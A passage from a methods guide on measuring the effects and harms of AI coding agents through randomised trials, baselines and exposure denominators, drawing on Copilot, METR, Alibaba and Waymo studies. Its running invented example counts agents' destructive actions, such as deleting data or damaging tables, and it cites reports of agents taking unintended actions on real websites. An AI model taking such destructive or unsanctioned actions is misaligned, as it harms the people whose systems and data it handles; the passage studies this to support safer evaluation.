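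Teams also often randomise a package of changes. In one trial at the consulting company Accenture, developers with access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type, also got a training session and encouragement from their managers to use it, so the result is the combined effect of all three. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial and two others. Random assignment also offers little protection against very large disruptions. The same paper describes an earlier experiment at Accenture that the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

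Not everyone who is given access to a tool uses it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The figure rose to 42.5% after two reminder emails several months later. Comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is what a manager deciding on a rollout wants to know, but it understates the effect on people who use the tool. If the agent adds 0.3 destructive actions per 1,000 tasks across the treatment group but only 60% of the engineers use it, the increase among users is about 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5 per 1,000 tasks. The division assumes that the groups do similar amounts of work, that nobody in the baseline group uses the agent, and that the offer changes nothing for engineers who ignore it.

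Comparing users with non-users throws away the randomisation, although it is simpler. Cui and colleagues calculated both kinds of estimate for the same companies. At Microsoft, the comparison based on who had adopted Copilot showed an 8% increase in completed work, while the randomised one showed 27%. At Accenture, the adoption-based estimate was the higher one, at 53% compared with 18%. The randomised estimates are imprecise, so some of the gap may be chance. But the error can apparently run in either direction, so a company cannot correct for it with a rule of thumb.

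### How many people a trial needs

Before recruiting anyone, a team should calculate how many participants it needs to detect an effect of a given size. By convention it accepts a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does, which amounts to a power of 80%. For two equal groups, the number of people per group is

n = 2(2.8/d)²

Here d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% error rate, and 0.84, for the 80% power. FOT-Net takes 0.2 as a typical small effect for a field operational test. For that effect, the formula gives 2 × 14², or 392 people per group, and FOT-Net recommends 400. For a medium effect of 0.5, the formula gives 63 and FOT-Net recommends 75.

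In a crossover, the total number of people is

n = 2(1 − r)(2.8/d)²

where r is the correlation between a person's results in the two periods. If r is 0, so that knowing someone's first result says nothing about the second, the trial needs 392 people in all. If r is 0.5, it needs 196. FOT-Net's own figure for a within-subjects design is one group of 400, so it is planning for the worst case. Careful drivers mostly stay careful, and a smaller group would often do.

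With 300 engineers per group, the invented company can detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, which may be a large change in output. Before the trial at Microsoft, developers in the control group completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week (proposed code changes, which usually go to a colleague for review). The standard deviation was 1.49, because in many weeks a developer completed none. An effect of 0.23 standard deviations is then 0.34 pull requests a week, or about 40% of the average. So if the company looked at a single week, it could miss a 30% change in output.

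Averaging over 12 weeks helps because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. It doesn't reduce lasting differences between engineers, which is one reason adding participants usually helps more than lengthening the trial. FOT-Net cites an analysis for euroFOT that reached the same conclusion. The company can also use each engineer's record from before the trial. If that record correlates at 0.5 with the engineer's results during the trial, adjusting for it lowers the detectable effect from 0.23 to 0.20.

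Randomising whole teams makes small effects harder to detect. Engineers on a team share code, deadlines and a manager, so another engineer from the same team adds less information than one from a different team. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates. For teams of six and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. The company's 300 engineers per group then provide as much information as 200 assigned individually, and the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.28 standard deviations. Microsoft used both methods, assigning 616 developers individually and 1,130 by team.

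These formulas suit measures such as hours per task, for which every engineer provides data every week. Destructive actions need a separate calculation based on counts, because they are so rare that most engineers will have none.

Another problem with the company's rule is that "not meaningfully above the baseline" could be read as "no statistically significant difference", a test that a trial with too few people will nearly always pass. A safer rule would set the largest increase the company would tolerate, say 0.5 per 1,000 tasks, and require the whole margin of error to lie below it. Under this rule, called a non-inferiority test, a trial that is too small gives an inconclusive result instead of a reassuring one. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), Tannenbaum uses a non-inferiority test to compare an AI sales agent with human sales staff. To pass, the agent's sales rate had to be credibly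 no more than 7% below theirs, and it passed with 11.26% against 11.20%.

### METR's trial of 2025

A trial can also randomise tasks instead of people. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The participants were 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude models of early 2025.

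The developers forecast that AI would reduce their task completion time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Economists and machine-learning researchers the team consulted had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Several features of the design would be useful in a trial of agents. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. This matters because AI can make code longer without making it do more. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on tasks with AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a gain. The researchers also used the forecasts to correct for the tasks with AI being somewhat harder by chance, which reduced the extra time those tasks took from 34% to 19%. They checked screen recordings and found three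 cases among 54 in which a developer used AI on a task that did not allow it.

The study is limited because it covered only 16 developers, who reported their own times and knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or later models.

The result is now out of date as a measure of AI. In a follow-up with tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first study, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, partly because developers withheld some tasks that they might have had to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several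 tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to define. The 2025 trial is still useful because it found a gap between what people believed and the times recorded, which is a reason not to use opinion as a baseline.

Randomising by task would let each engineer in the invented company serve as their own comparison, but it would make harms that surface late harder to attribute. If an agent damaged a table during one task, the engineer might discover it two weeks later in a task without the agent. The company would have to trace each loss to its origin before assigning it to a condition. Assigning each engineer to one condition for the whole 12 weeks avoids some of that work, so it is better for measuring harm, even if it is less efficient for measuring speed.

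### Randomised rollouts at work

Companies have run much larger trials by giving a new tool to a random share of their staff. Cui and colleagues combined three such trials of Copilot, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The first began in September 2022. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. Even with this many developers, the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%, because output varied widely between developers and many of those given the tool were slow to try it or never did. These trials are also dated, since Copilot at that time completed lines of code and did not carry out tasks.

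Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an August 2024 trial at Alibaba of something closer to an agent, though the system is old by now. It could handle a customer's chat from start to finish, while a human worker supervised and took over when necessary. Of 647 workers, 302 supervised the agent and 345 handled every chat themselves. The trial had a 14-day baseline, a 17-day treatment period and 680,676 chats.

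Only 5.8% of the chats were simple enough for the agent, but Alibaba labelled them in both groups, so the researchers could compare the chats that the agent was allowed to handle with the same kind of chat in the control group. The chats open to the agent were 16.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. People handled the remaining chats in both groups, and customers rated these 0.09 points higher in the treatment group, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Across all chats, the trial found no significant change in ratings, so the overall figure alone would not have revealed either difference.

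The invented company could use the same label by having engineers in both groups mark each task, before starting, as one they would or would not hand to an agent. Otherwise it may compare the tasks engineers gave to the agent, which are probably the easier ones, with everything the baseline group did.

The same study also includes a less reliable comparison of this kind. In 954 chats, software detected that the customer was frustrated with the agent and called in the worker. Wang and colleagues matched each with a similar chat from the control group, using 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, and found that ratings were 0.93 points lower in the 954 chats. But these chats were selected because the customer had become unhappy, while customers in many of the matched chats probably stayed calm, so some of the gap would exist even if the agent were as good as a person.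 The 0.41 figure does not have this problem, because it covers all the chats of that kind, including those that went well.

Tannenbaum's more recent trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, a specially trained sales agent called Javo, or an agent that had the same interface and tools but ran on a general-purpose model. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's human staff instead. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, sales were 21.6% higher with Javo than with the general-purpose agent.

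Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, so the figures need confirmation from someone else. Some of the comparisons also cover only visitors who opened a chat. That is reasonable for comparing the two agents, which looked identical, but the human staff used the site's usual chat window, which may have attracted a different kind of customer. The design is still worth copying. For two months before the trial, the researchers assigned visitors to groups but gave none of them an agent, to check that the groups did not differ without one. The check failed on two of the 100 sites. The invented company could do the same with its own assignment and logs during the 12 weeks before the trial.

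Such results remain hard to combine because two trials can share a baseline and still measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a single study typically uses five.

### Five baselines for one agent

Tannenbaum's trial used three comparisons because each informs a different decision: whether to have an agent at all, which model to put in it, and whether it can stand in for staff. The choice of comparison also affects how harmful an agent appears. The table below shows how much, using invented baseline rates and the invented company's agent, which causes 1 destructive action per 1,000 tasks.

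| Baseline | Question it answers | Invented rate per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers without any AI | What does using AI change? | 0.6 |
| Engineers with the tools they already have | What does adding this agent change? | 0.8 |
| The previous version of the agent | Should the company accept the update? | 1.4 |
| Existing software, such as a script that clears old test data | Is an agent as safe as ordinary automation for this job? | 0.1, on the few tasks the script can do |
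| Engineers a year from now, without this agent | What will the agent change once it is in wide use? | 0.9, a projection |

The agent causes 67% more destructive actions than engineers working without AI, but 29% fewer than its previous version. A supplier will be tempted to quote only the comparison with the previous version, because it makes the agent look safer.

People working without AI are the natural baseline for testing whether agents bring new risk into a company. They are a poor baseline if the company's engineers already use AI, because nobody there is choosing between the agent and no AI. Innamaa and colleagues describe a similar case in tests of automated motorway driving, which can be compared with driving cars that have no automation or cars that already have adaptive cruise control. If many drivers already have adaptive cruise control, the first comparison counts benefits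 they already get as benefits of the new system.

Most companies now have some AI in their baseline, whether they intend it or not. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Engineers who adopted them merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers had already been using older forms of Copilot for years, so the figure is the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools.

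Access was not randomised in that study, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of engineers who never used the agents, chosen so that its output tracked the adopters' output over the 15 months before. As a check, they reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and, as expected, found no effect at that date (−1.1%). The check cannot rule out that the early adopters were about to start a busy project anyway. In a second analysis, they compared each engineer's weeks with one another and found 50% more merged pull requests in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. They call this an association, because engineers may use the agent most when their tasks are light. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

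Comparing a new version with the previous one is the easiest trial to run. Everyone has an agent, so nobody feels deprived, and the company can often hide which version an engineer has. It can't hide the difference when half the engineers have no agent. But a series of these trials shows only how each version compares with the one before. To learn how the current version compares with people, the company also needs at least one trial that compared an earlier version with engineers working alone. It can then multiply the ratios from successive trials. If the first version caused 1.5 times as many destructive actions as engineers alone, and each of the next two caused 0.8 times as many as its predecessor, the third causes 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.96, times as many as engineers alone. However, each trial adds its own margin of error, and the calculation assumes that the engineers and the tasks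 have stayed the same.

Existing software is an easily overlooked baseline. A script that clears old test data every night does only that, usually in the same way each time, and costs almost nothing to run. An agent may be worth having because it can handle cases the script does not recognise, but it may well do worse than the script on cases both can handle. The comparison has to be limited to these shared cases, because the script has no results for the others.

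The projected baseline comes from the evaluation of automated vehicles. EU-CEM's *Experimental design* (2025) recommends predicting changes that will happen anyway, such as an ageing population and more electric cars, so that a study attributes to automation only what automation causes. In their handbook, Innamaa and colleagues explain that a present-day baseline avoids uncertain forecasts but combines today's traffic with widespread automation, a world that will not exist. A future baseline is more realistic but depends on the forecast.

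For coding agents, even a one-year forecast is shaky, because the tools engineers would otherwise use are changing as fast as the agent. A company could use several projections and check whether it would make the same decision under each. No trial can measure a projected baseline, so the company should report it separately from the rates it observed.

If the invented company can run only one comparison, it should compare the agent with the tools its engineers already have, because they will keep using those if it rejects the agent. In the example so far, the baseline group has simply worked without the agent. The company should write down which other AI tools that group may use and hold both groups to the same list.

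### Staggered rollout

A company that has decided to give everyone the agent can still create a baseline through a staggered rollout. It divides its staff into groups and randomly assigns each group a starting date. Until the last group starts, the groups that have the agent serve as the treatment and those still waiting serve as the baseline. Making people wait is easier to justify than never giving them the agent.

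The invented company could form six groups of 100 engineers. Nobody has the agent in weeks 1 and 2. The first group starts in week 3, the second in week 5, and so on until the fifth starts in week 11. The sixth waits until the trial ends. Every group contributes weeks without the agent, and all but the last also contribute weeks with it. In weeks 11 and 12, only 100 engineers still lack the agent, and they are the baseline for the 500 who have it. The design therefore provides the least evidence about the period when users have had the most practice, which is when complacency might set in.

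Engineers who know that they will get the agent in two weeks may put off tedious work until then, which makes their last weeks without it a less reliable baseline. The standard regression for data from staggered starts, with one term for each person and one for each week, partly uses groups that started early as a comparison for groups that start later. If the agent's effect grows with practice, this subtracts some of the growth and makes the estimate too low. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each group only with groups that have not started yet.

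A staggered rollout can also fail by moving too fast. At the electronics manufacturer in the study by Cui and colleagues, 3,054 developers got Copilot in a random order, but all of them had access after about six weeks. The estimated gain was 54%, with a margin of error from roughly −30% to +138%. Although this was the largest of the three trials, its result is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain. A staggered rollout needs long gaps between groups, and managers who are pleased with the first results will want to shorten them.

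### When nobody works without AI

Field trials tend to lose their control groups. Microsoft's trial of Copilot ended in May 2023 because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. Alibaba gave its assistant and later its agent to all workers on the day after each trial ended. Once the control group is gone, nobody can repeat the measurement with a better agent, and there is no baseline for measuring a harm that takes six months to appear.

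One substitute is a comparison with an earlier period. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. This inference depends on lines of code being no worse and no wordier than before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Other things can also change at a company over those years, including who works there and what they build. FOT-Net calls such outside events "history", and no calculation can remove their effects when everyone has moved from one condition to the other.

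Another substitute is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on a small but growing share of working days. The method costs little and works on any archive, but any error in the estimates carries over into the result. A team could test the estimates by paying a few engineers to do a random sample of the tasks without AI. It is also hard to see how the method would work for harm, since a model would have to guess which files a person would have deleted by mistake.

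A company can instead keep a small group without the agent, but its estimates will be less precise. If the invented company held back only 60 of its 600 engineers, chosen at random, the smallest effect it could detect would rise from 0.23 to 0.38 standard deviations. Rotating the 60 every few months would share out the time spent without the agent, though carry-over from using it would affect the results of engineers who had just given it up.

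The company could also randomise the agent's settings instead of access to it. Every engineer would have the agent, but for a random half it would ask before deleting anything, or have no permission to touch shared data. This trial could show which settings make the agent safer, a question that will still be open when everyone has an agent. It cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people.

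## Exposure: counting the opportunities for something to go wrong

The invented company has to divide each count of destructive actions by the exposure, whichever baseline it chooses, because ten in 10,000 tasks is a much lower rate than ten in 100.

### Counts without a denominator

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in the US, but not how far the vehicles drove. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of the reports about driver assistance systems concern Tesla, which reflects the size of Tesla's fleet and not necessarily a higher risk per mile. Among operators of driverless cars, only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Outsiders cannot tell how often the other operators' cars crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded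 by US insurers.

Counts can even rise while risk falls. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind that statement, counted 16 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in 2023 that were serious enough for a police report, and 47 in 2024. But the cars drove more than four times as far in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

Some reports about AI agents also lack a denominator, including Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure of unintended actions on real websites. When reports do give one, the rates can still be hard to compare. Anthropic's first scan of its security tests found roughly 2 incidents per 100,000 transcripts, while the rate in the UK AI Security Institute's test was 21% of runs.

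These two rates differ by a factor of about 10,000, largely because their denominators include different kinds of runs. The institute's runs all had internet access and a hacking task, so something could have gone wrong in any of them. In Anthropic's scan, any run without a working connection could not have harmed an outsider, and excluding those runs would raise the rate.

### What road researchers divide by

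Most road studies divide by distance, which is easy to measure and roughly tracks how much people drive. Dividing by hours can be better for comparing city driving with motorway driving, because a slow car spends longer among other vehicles for each kilometre. Dividing by trips suits risks that occur mainly at the start or end of a journey, such as reversing out of a parking space.

The best denominator for a particular kind of crash is often the number of encounters in which it could happen. To measure how safely a car turns left across oncoming traffic, a team would divide the number of crashes during such turns by the number of turns. Few public statistics include the number of turns, but a team can count them if the car records continuously.

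Researchers also split exposure by conditions, because a kilometre on an empty road at noon is less risky than one in a city centre after midnight. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, estimated human crash rates by hour in four US counties. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the rates were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends, depending on crash severity.

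The numerator has to match the denominator too. In an example from Waymo's safety data page, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A company that reports on its own fleet counts crashed vehicles, because it records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. If it compares its rate with a human rate based on crashes, a fleet as safe as human drivers will look twice as dangerous in this example. Across the US in 2022, the human rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

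The invented company needs a similar rule for when two agents overwrite the same file. It can count one incident or count the two agents involved, as long as it applies the same rule when two engineers do this.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with serious injury or death, the rate is 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

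To calculate the human benchmark, researchers take police-reported crashes and mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of street that Waymo's cars use, which excludes freeways. They then weight each part of a county by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. The benchmark depends heavily on location. For injury crashes, it is 2.49 per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco.

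Until recently, this method ignored the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Scanlon and colleagues added hourly traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company. Their study, which Waymo (2026) announced in July, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's cars drove a larger share of their miles late at night and in dense areas than human drivers did. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often per mile as human drivers overall.

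| Outcome | Waymo compared with the matched human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Without the matching, the reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%. The human data cover only 2023, while Waymo's crash data run to 2025, so a change in human driving after 2023 would distort the comparison.

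### Unreported crashes

Waymo cites a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. Waymo itself has to report even minor contact, so its page multiplies the human rate for injury crashes by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47, to account for the unreported 32%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. It makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

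Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the automated vehicles' record. They read written accounts of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. Only 22% met this test, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

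A trial of coding agents will have the same imbalance. The agent's logger records every deletion, whereas an engineer who deletes the wrong folder may restore it from a backup and tell nobody. The company could estimate how many such cases it misses by comparing a sample of backup restorations with the engineers' reports. It could also count only losses serious enough that both agents and engineers would have to report them, but that would leave fewer events to analyse.

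### How far the independent check supports Waymo

The IIHS study found a clear overall reduction, but the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own peer-reviewed analyses.

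The IIHS study confirms the direction of Waymo's safety advantage more firmly than its size. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's page uses 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the city weighted towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury rate is 76% lower than the human rate by the IIHS method and 90% lower by Waymo's. Waymo's method seems better suited to measuring how safe its cars are where they drive, but an outsider would find it harder to reproduce.

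The check is also only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the accounts that the researchers read. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for these studies. A company trying out an agent can avoid some of this dependence by counting tasks in its own systems instead of relying on the supplier's figures.

Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Matching the human benchmark to those roads makes the comparison fair, but the result provides no evidence about other roads. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe", because the human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that its page measures the change from the status quo, and that it uses a separate internal process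 to decide whether a car is safe enough.

### Comparing crashes when nobody publishes the miles

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examines whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, without using mileage. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' accounts and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Most of the analysis was restricted to driverless operation. Single-vehicle crashes were a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were also a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

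The share of crashes of each kind doesn't show whether a fleet crashes more or less overall. If one kind becomes rarer, the others make up a larger share of the total even if their rates have not changed.

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. It assumes that the cars struck from behind are a fair sample of the cars on the road. The ratio of striking cars to struck cars is 1 for human drivers in general, but it was 0.121 for driverless cars (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they were struck far more often than they struck another car. The assumption fails if driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, and the ratio then makes them look safer than they are. Jang found no sign of this in the data.

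Researchers could compare the mix of incidents in public collections of agent failures in the same way, for example to see whether deletions make up a larger share of one agent's incidents than of another's. But companies were required to report the crashes that Jang studied, and when people submit incidents by choice or journalists have to find them, the mix depends partly on what people consider worth reporting.

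### Choosing a denominator for an agent

An agent's work can be counted in several ways, whereas a car's use is usually measured in miles. The table below compares two hypothetical agents, each used by 300 engineers. Agent A causes 10 destructive actions and agent B causes 20.

| Denominator | Agent A: exposure and rate | Agent B: exposure and rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300; 3.3 per 100 | 300; 6.7 per 100 | A |
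| Sessions | 5,000; 2.0 per 1,000 | 8,000; 2.5 per 1,000 | A |
| Tasks | 10,000; 1.0 per 1,000 | 10,000; 2.0 per 1,000 | A |
| Tool calls | 200,000; 5.0 per 100,000 | 800,000; 2.5 per 100,000 | B |
| Hours of unattended work | 500; 20 per 1,000 | 4,000; 5 per 1,000 | B |
| Tasks with permission to delete | 1,000; 10 per 1,000 | 5,000; 4 per 1,000 | B |

Depending on how it counts exposure, a supplier could truthfully advertise either agent as the safer one. A rate per user helps estimate how many people will have a bad experience, but it counts someone who tries the agent once the same as someone who runs it all day. Sessions are convenient because software already logs them, but one engineer may open a new session for every question while another keeps the same one open for a week.

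Tool calls, the individual commands an agent issues, make a poor denominator for harm. If one agent needs 80 calls for a job that another does in 20, and both make the same number of errors, the first appears safer because its errors are spread over more calls. Hours have a similar defect, since an agent that becomes twice as fast but makes as many errors per task will have double the error rate per hour. A team that divides by hours also has to decide whether three agents working side by side for an hour count as one hour or three. But unattended hours do measure how long an agent could act with nobody there to stop it.

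Tasks are closer to what the company wants done than agent tool calls or unattended agent hours are. They also allow a comparison with engineers working without the agent, who complete tasks but have no tool calls or agent hours to count. Tasks vary in size, though, and agents may encourage engineers to split work into smaller pieces, which would lower the rate of problems per task without making anything safer. Defining the tasks before anyone knows who will use the agent prevents this.

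Opportunities for a given harm are the closest match to encounters on the road. For destructive actions, these are the tasks in which the agent had permission to delete. The rate per opportunity shows that agent B is more careful with this permission than A, even though B causes more damage per task because it has the permission five times as often. If B could do the same work with fewer permissions, this rate would not show the benefit of removing the others. The company should therefore report destructive actions both per task and per opportunity, along with how often the agent had permission. It should also report the denominator when the count is zero, because zero in 50 tasks is weak evidence.

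The way a team writes a rate can also mislead. Waymo advises against quoting miles between crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but going from 750,000 to 1,000,000, which is also an increase of 250,000 miles, cuts it by only a quarter. For the same reason, destructive actions per 1,000 tasks are easier to compare than tasks per destructive action.

### A worked example: the mix of tasks

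Suppose the invented company lets its agent work on production systems as well as on routine jobs. These are new invented figures, with more harm than before:

| Kind of task | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9 destructive actions in 9,000 tasks (1.0 per 1,000) | 4 in 5,000 (0.8 per 1,000) |
| Production system | 10 in 1,000 (10 per 1,000) | 40 in 5,000 (8 per 1,000) |
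| All tasks | 19 in 10,000 (1.9 per 1,000) | 44 in 10,000 (4.4 per 1,000) |

Overall, the agent looks 57% safer, but within each kind of task its rate of problems is 25% higher. Both figures are correct, because routine work, where little goes wrong, made up nine tenths of the tasks for engineers with the agent and only half for the others. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

Standardisation removes the difference in mix by applying the same weights to both groups:

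R = w₁(d₁/n₁) + w₂(d₂/n₂) + …

For each kind of task, d is the number of destructive actions, n is the number of tasks, and w is that kind's share of a common mix. With an equal mix, the rate is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per 1,000 with the agent and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.4 per 1,000 without it.

The weights should match the mix of work the company expects to do. If 90% of it is routine, the rates per 1,000 tasks are 1.9 with the agent and 1.52 without. The rate with the agent is still 25% higher, but the difference has fallen from 1.1 to 0.38. The percentage doesn't change in this example because it is the same for both kinds of task. If the agent were better at one kind and worse at the other, the choice of weights could determine which group had the lower overall rate.

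Standardising does not always change much. Weighting the human rates in the IIHS study by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84 per million miles and Waymo's reduction from 68% to 67%.

The counts in the invented trial are too small to show whether the agent is safer than the engineers. If destructive actions occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's standardised rate runs from about 2.4 to 8.6 per 1,000, and for the baseline from 3.1 to 5.7. With both kinds of task combined, the agent's rate could be anywhere from about 30% lower than the engineers' to more than twice as high. Nearly all the uncertainty about the agent comes from its production work, with 10 events in 1,000 tasks, so adding 1,000 production tasks would reduce it far more than adding 9,000 routine ones. If a single run caused several of those 10 events, the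 uncertainty is even greater.

The crude comparison looks much more certain. Its interval runs from 26% to 75% safer, which is easily statistically significant, and a manager could approve the agent on that basis. The standardised comparison would fail the rule from the previous section, which allows an increase of at most 0.5 per 1,000 tasks, because its margin of error includes increases of up to about 4.5.

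Because the company assigned its engineers at random, the crude drop from 44 destructive actions to 19 is still a fair estimate of how access to the agent affected harm within the group over the 12 weeks. Whether the agent prevented that harm depends on why the engineers with access completed 4,000 fewer production tasks. It did if it made the tasks unnecessary, but if the engineers postponed them or left them to colleagues, the harm may simply occur later or elsewhere.

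Random assignment no longer protects the comparison within each kind of task from bias. The engineers with the agent may have kept only the hardest production tasks, which would make the agent look worse than it is. The labels that both groups give their tasks in advance would help reveal this.

### When the system changes the exposure

A new system can change how much people do, as well as how safely they do it. The EU-CEM handbook by Innamaa and colleagues lists changes in exposure among nine mechanisms through which automated driving can affect society. It also reproduces a scheme by the traffic researcher Göran Nilsson, which divides traffic safety into three dimensions. As a formula for injuries:

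injuries = exposure × (crashes ÷ exposure) × (injuries ÷ crashes)

A study of crash rates measures only the middle term. Teoh and colleagues warn that if robotaxis add traffic, this could reduce or even reverse their benefit to the population. They also found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Empty cars lower the third term because fewer people are there to be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in injury between driverless and human crashes, and this part of the benefit does not come from better driving.

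Suppose the invented company gets an improved agent that causes 25% fewer destructive actions per task than engineers do, on every kind of task. Without the agent, a group completes 10,000 tasks, half of them on production systems, and causes 44 destructive actions. With it, the group works faster and attempts 16,000 tasks with the same mix. The rate falls from 4.4 to 3.3 destructive actions per 1,000 tasks, but the total rises to about 53, so the company loses more data even though each task is safer.

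The break-even point is one divided by the relative rate, here 1/0.75, so total harm rises once the group attempts more than a third more tasks. In the Microsoft study described earlier, engineers who adopted command-line agents merged an estimated 24% more pull requests. If tasks grew by the same proportion, an agent would need a harm rate at least 19% below the baseline to keep total harm from rising. The extra work may be valuable enough to justify more harm, but the company can judge that only if it has measured both.

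A trial can measure this change only if it leaves people free to do more. In the invented example, each group completed 10,000 tasks. If the company had set that number as a quota, the rates would have been easier to compare, but the quota would have hidden one of the agent's main effects. The company should let the number vary and report tasks per engineer as a result in its own right. Some of the additional tasks will be ones nobody would have attempted without the agent, such as rewriting an old program that the engineers had put up with. The company should list these separately because they have no counterpart in the baseline.

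### From the trial to the whole company

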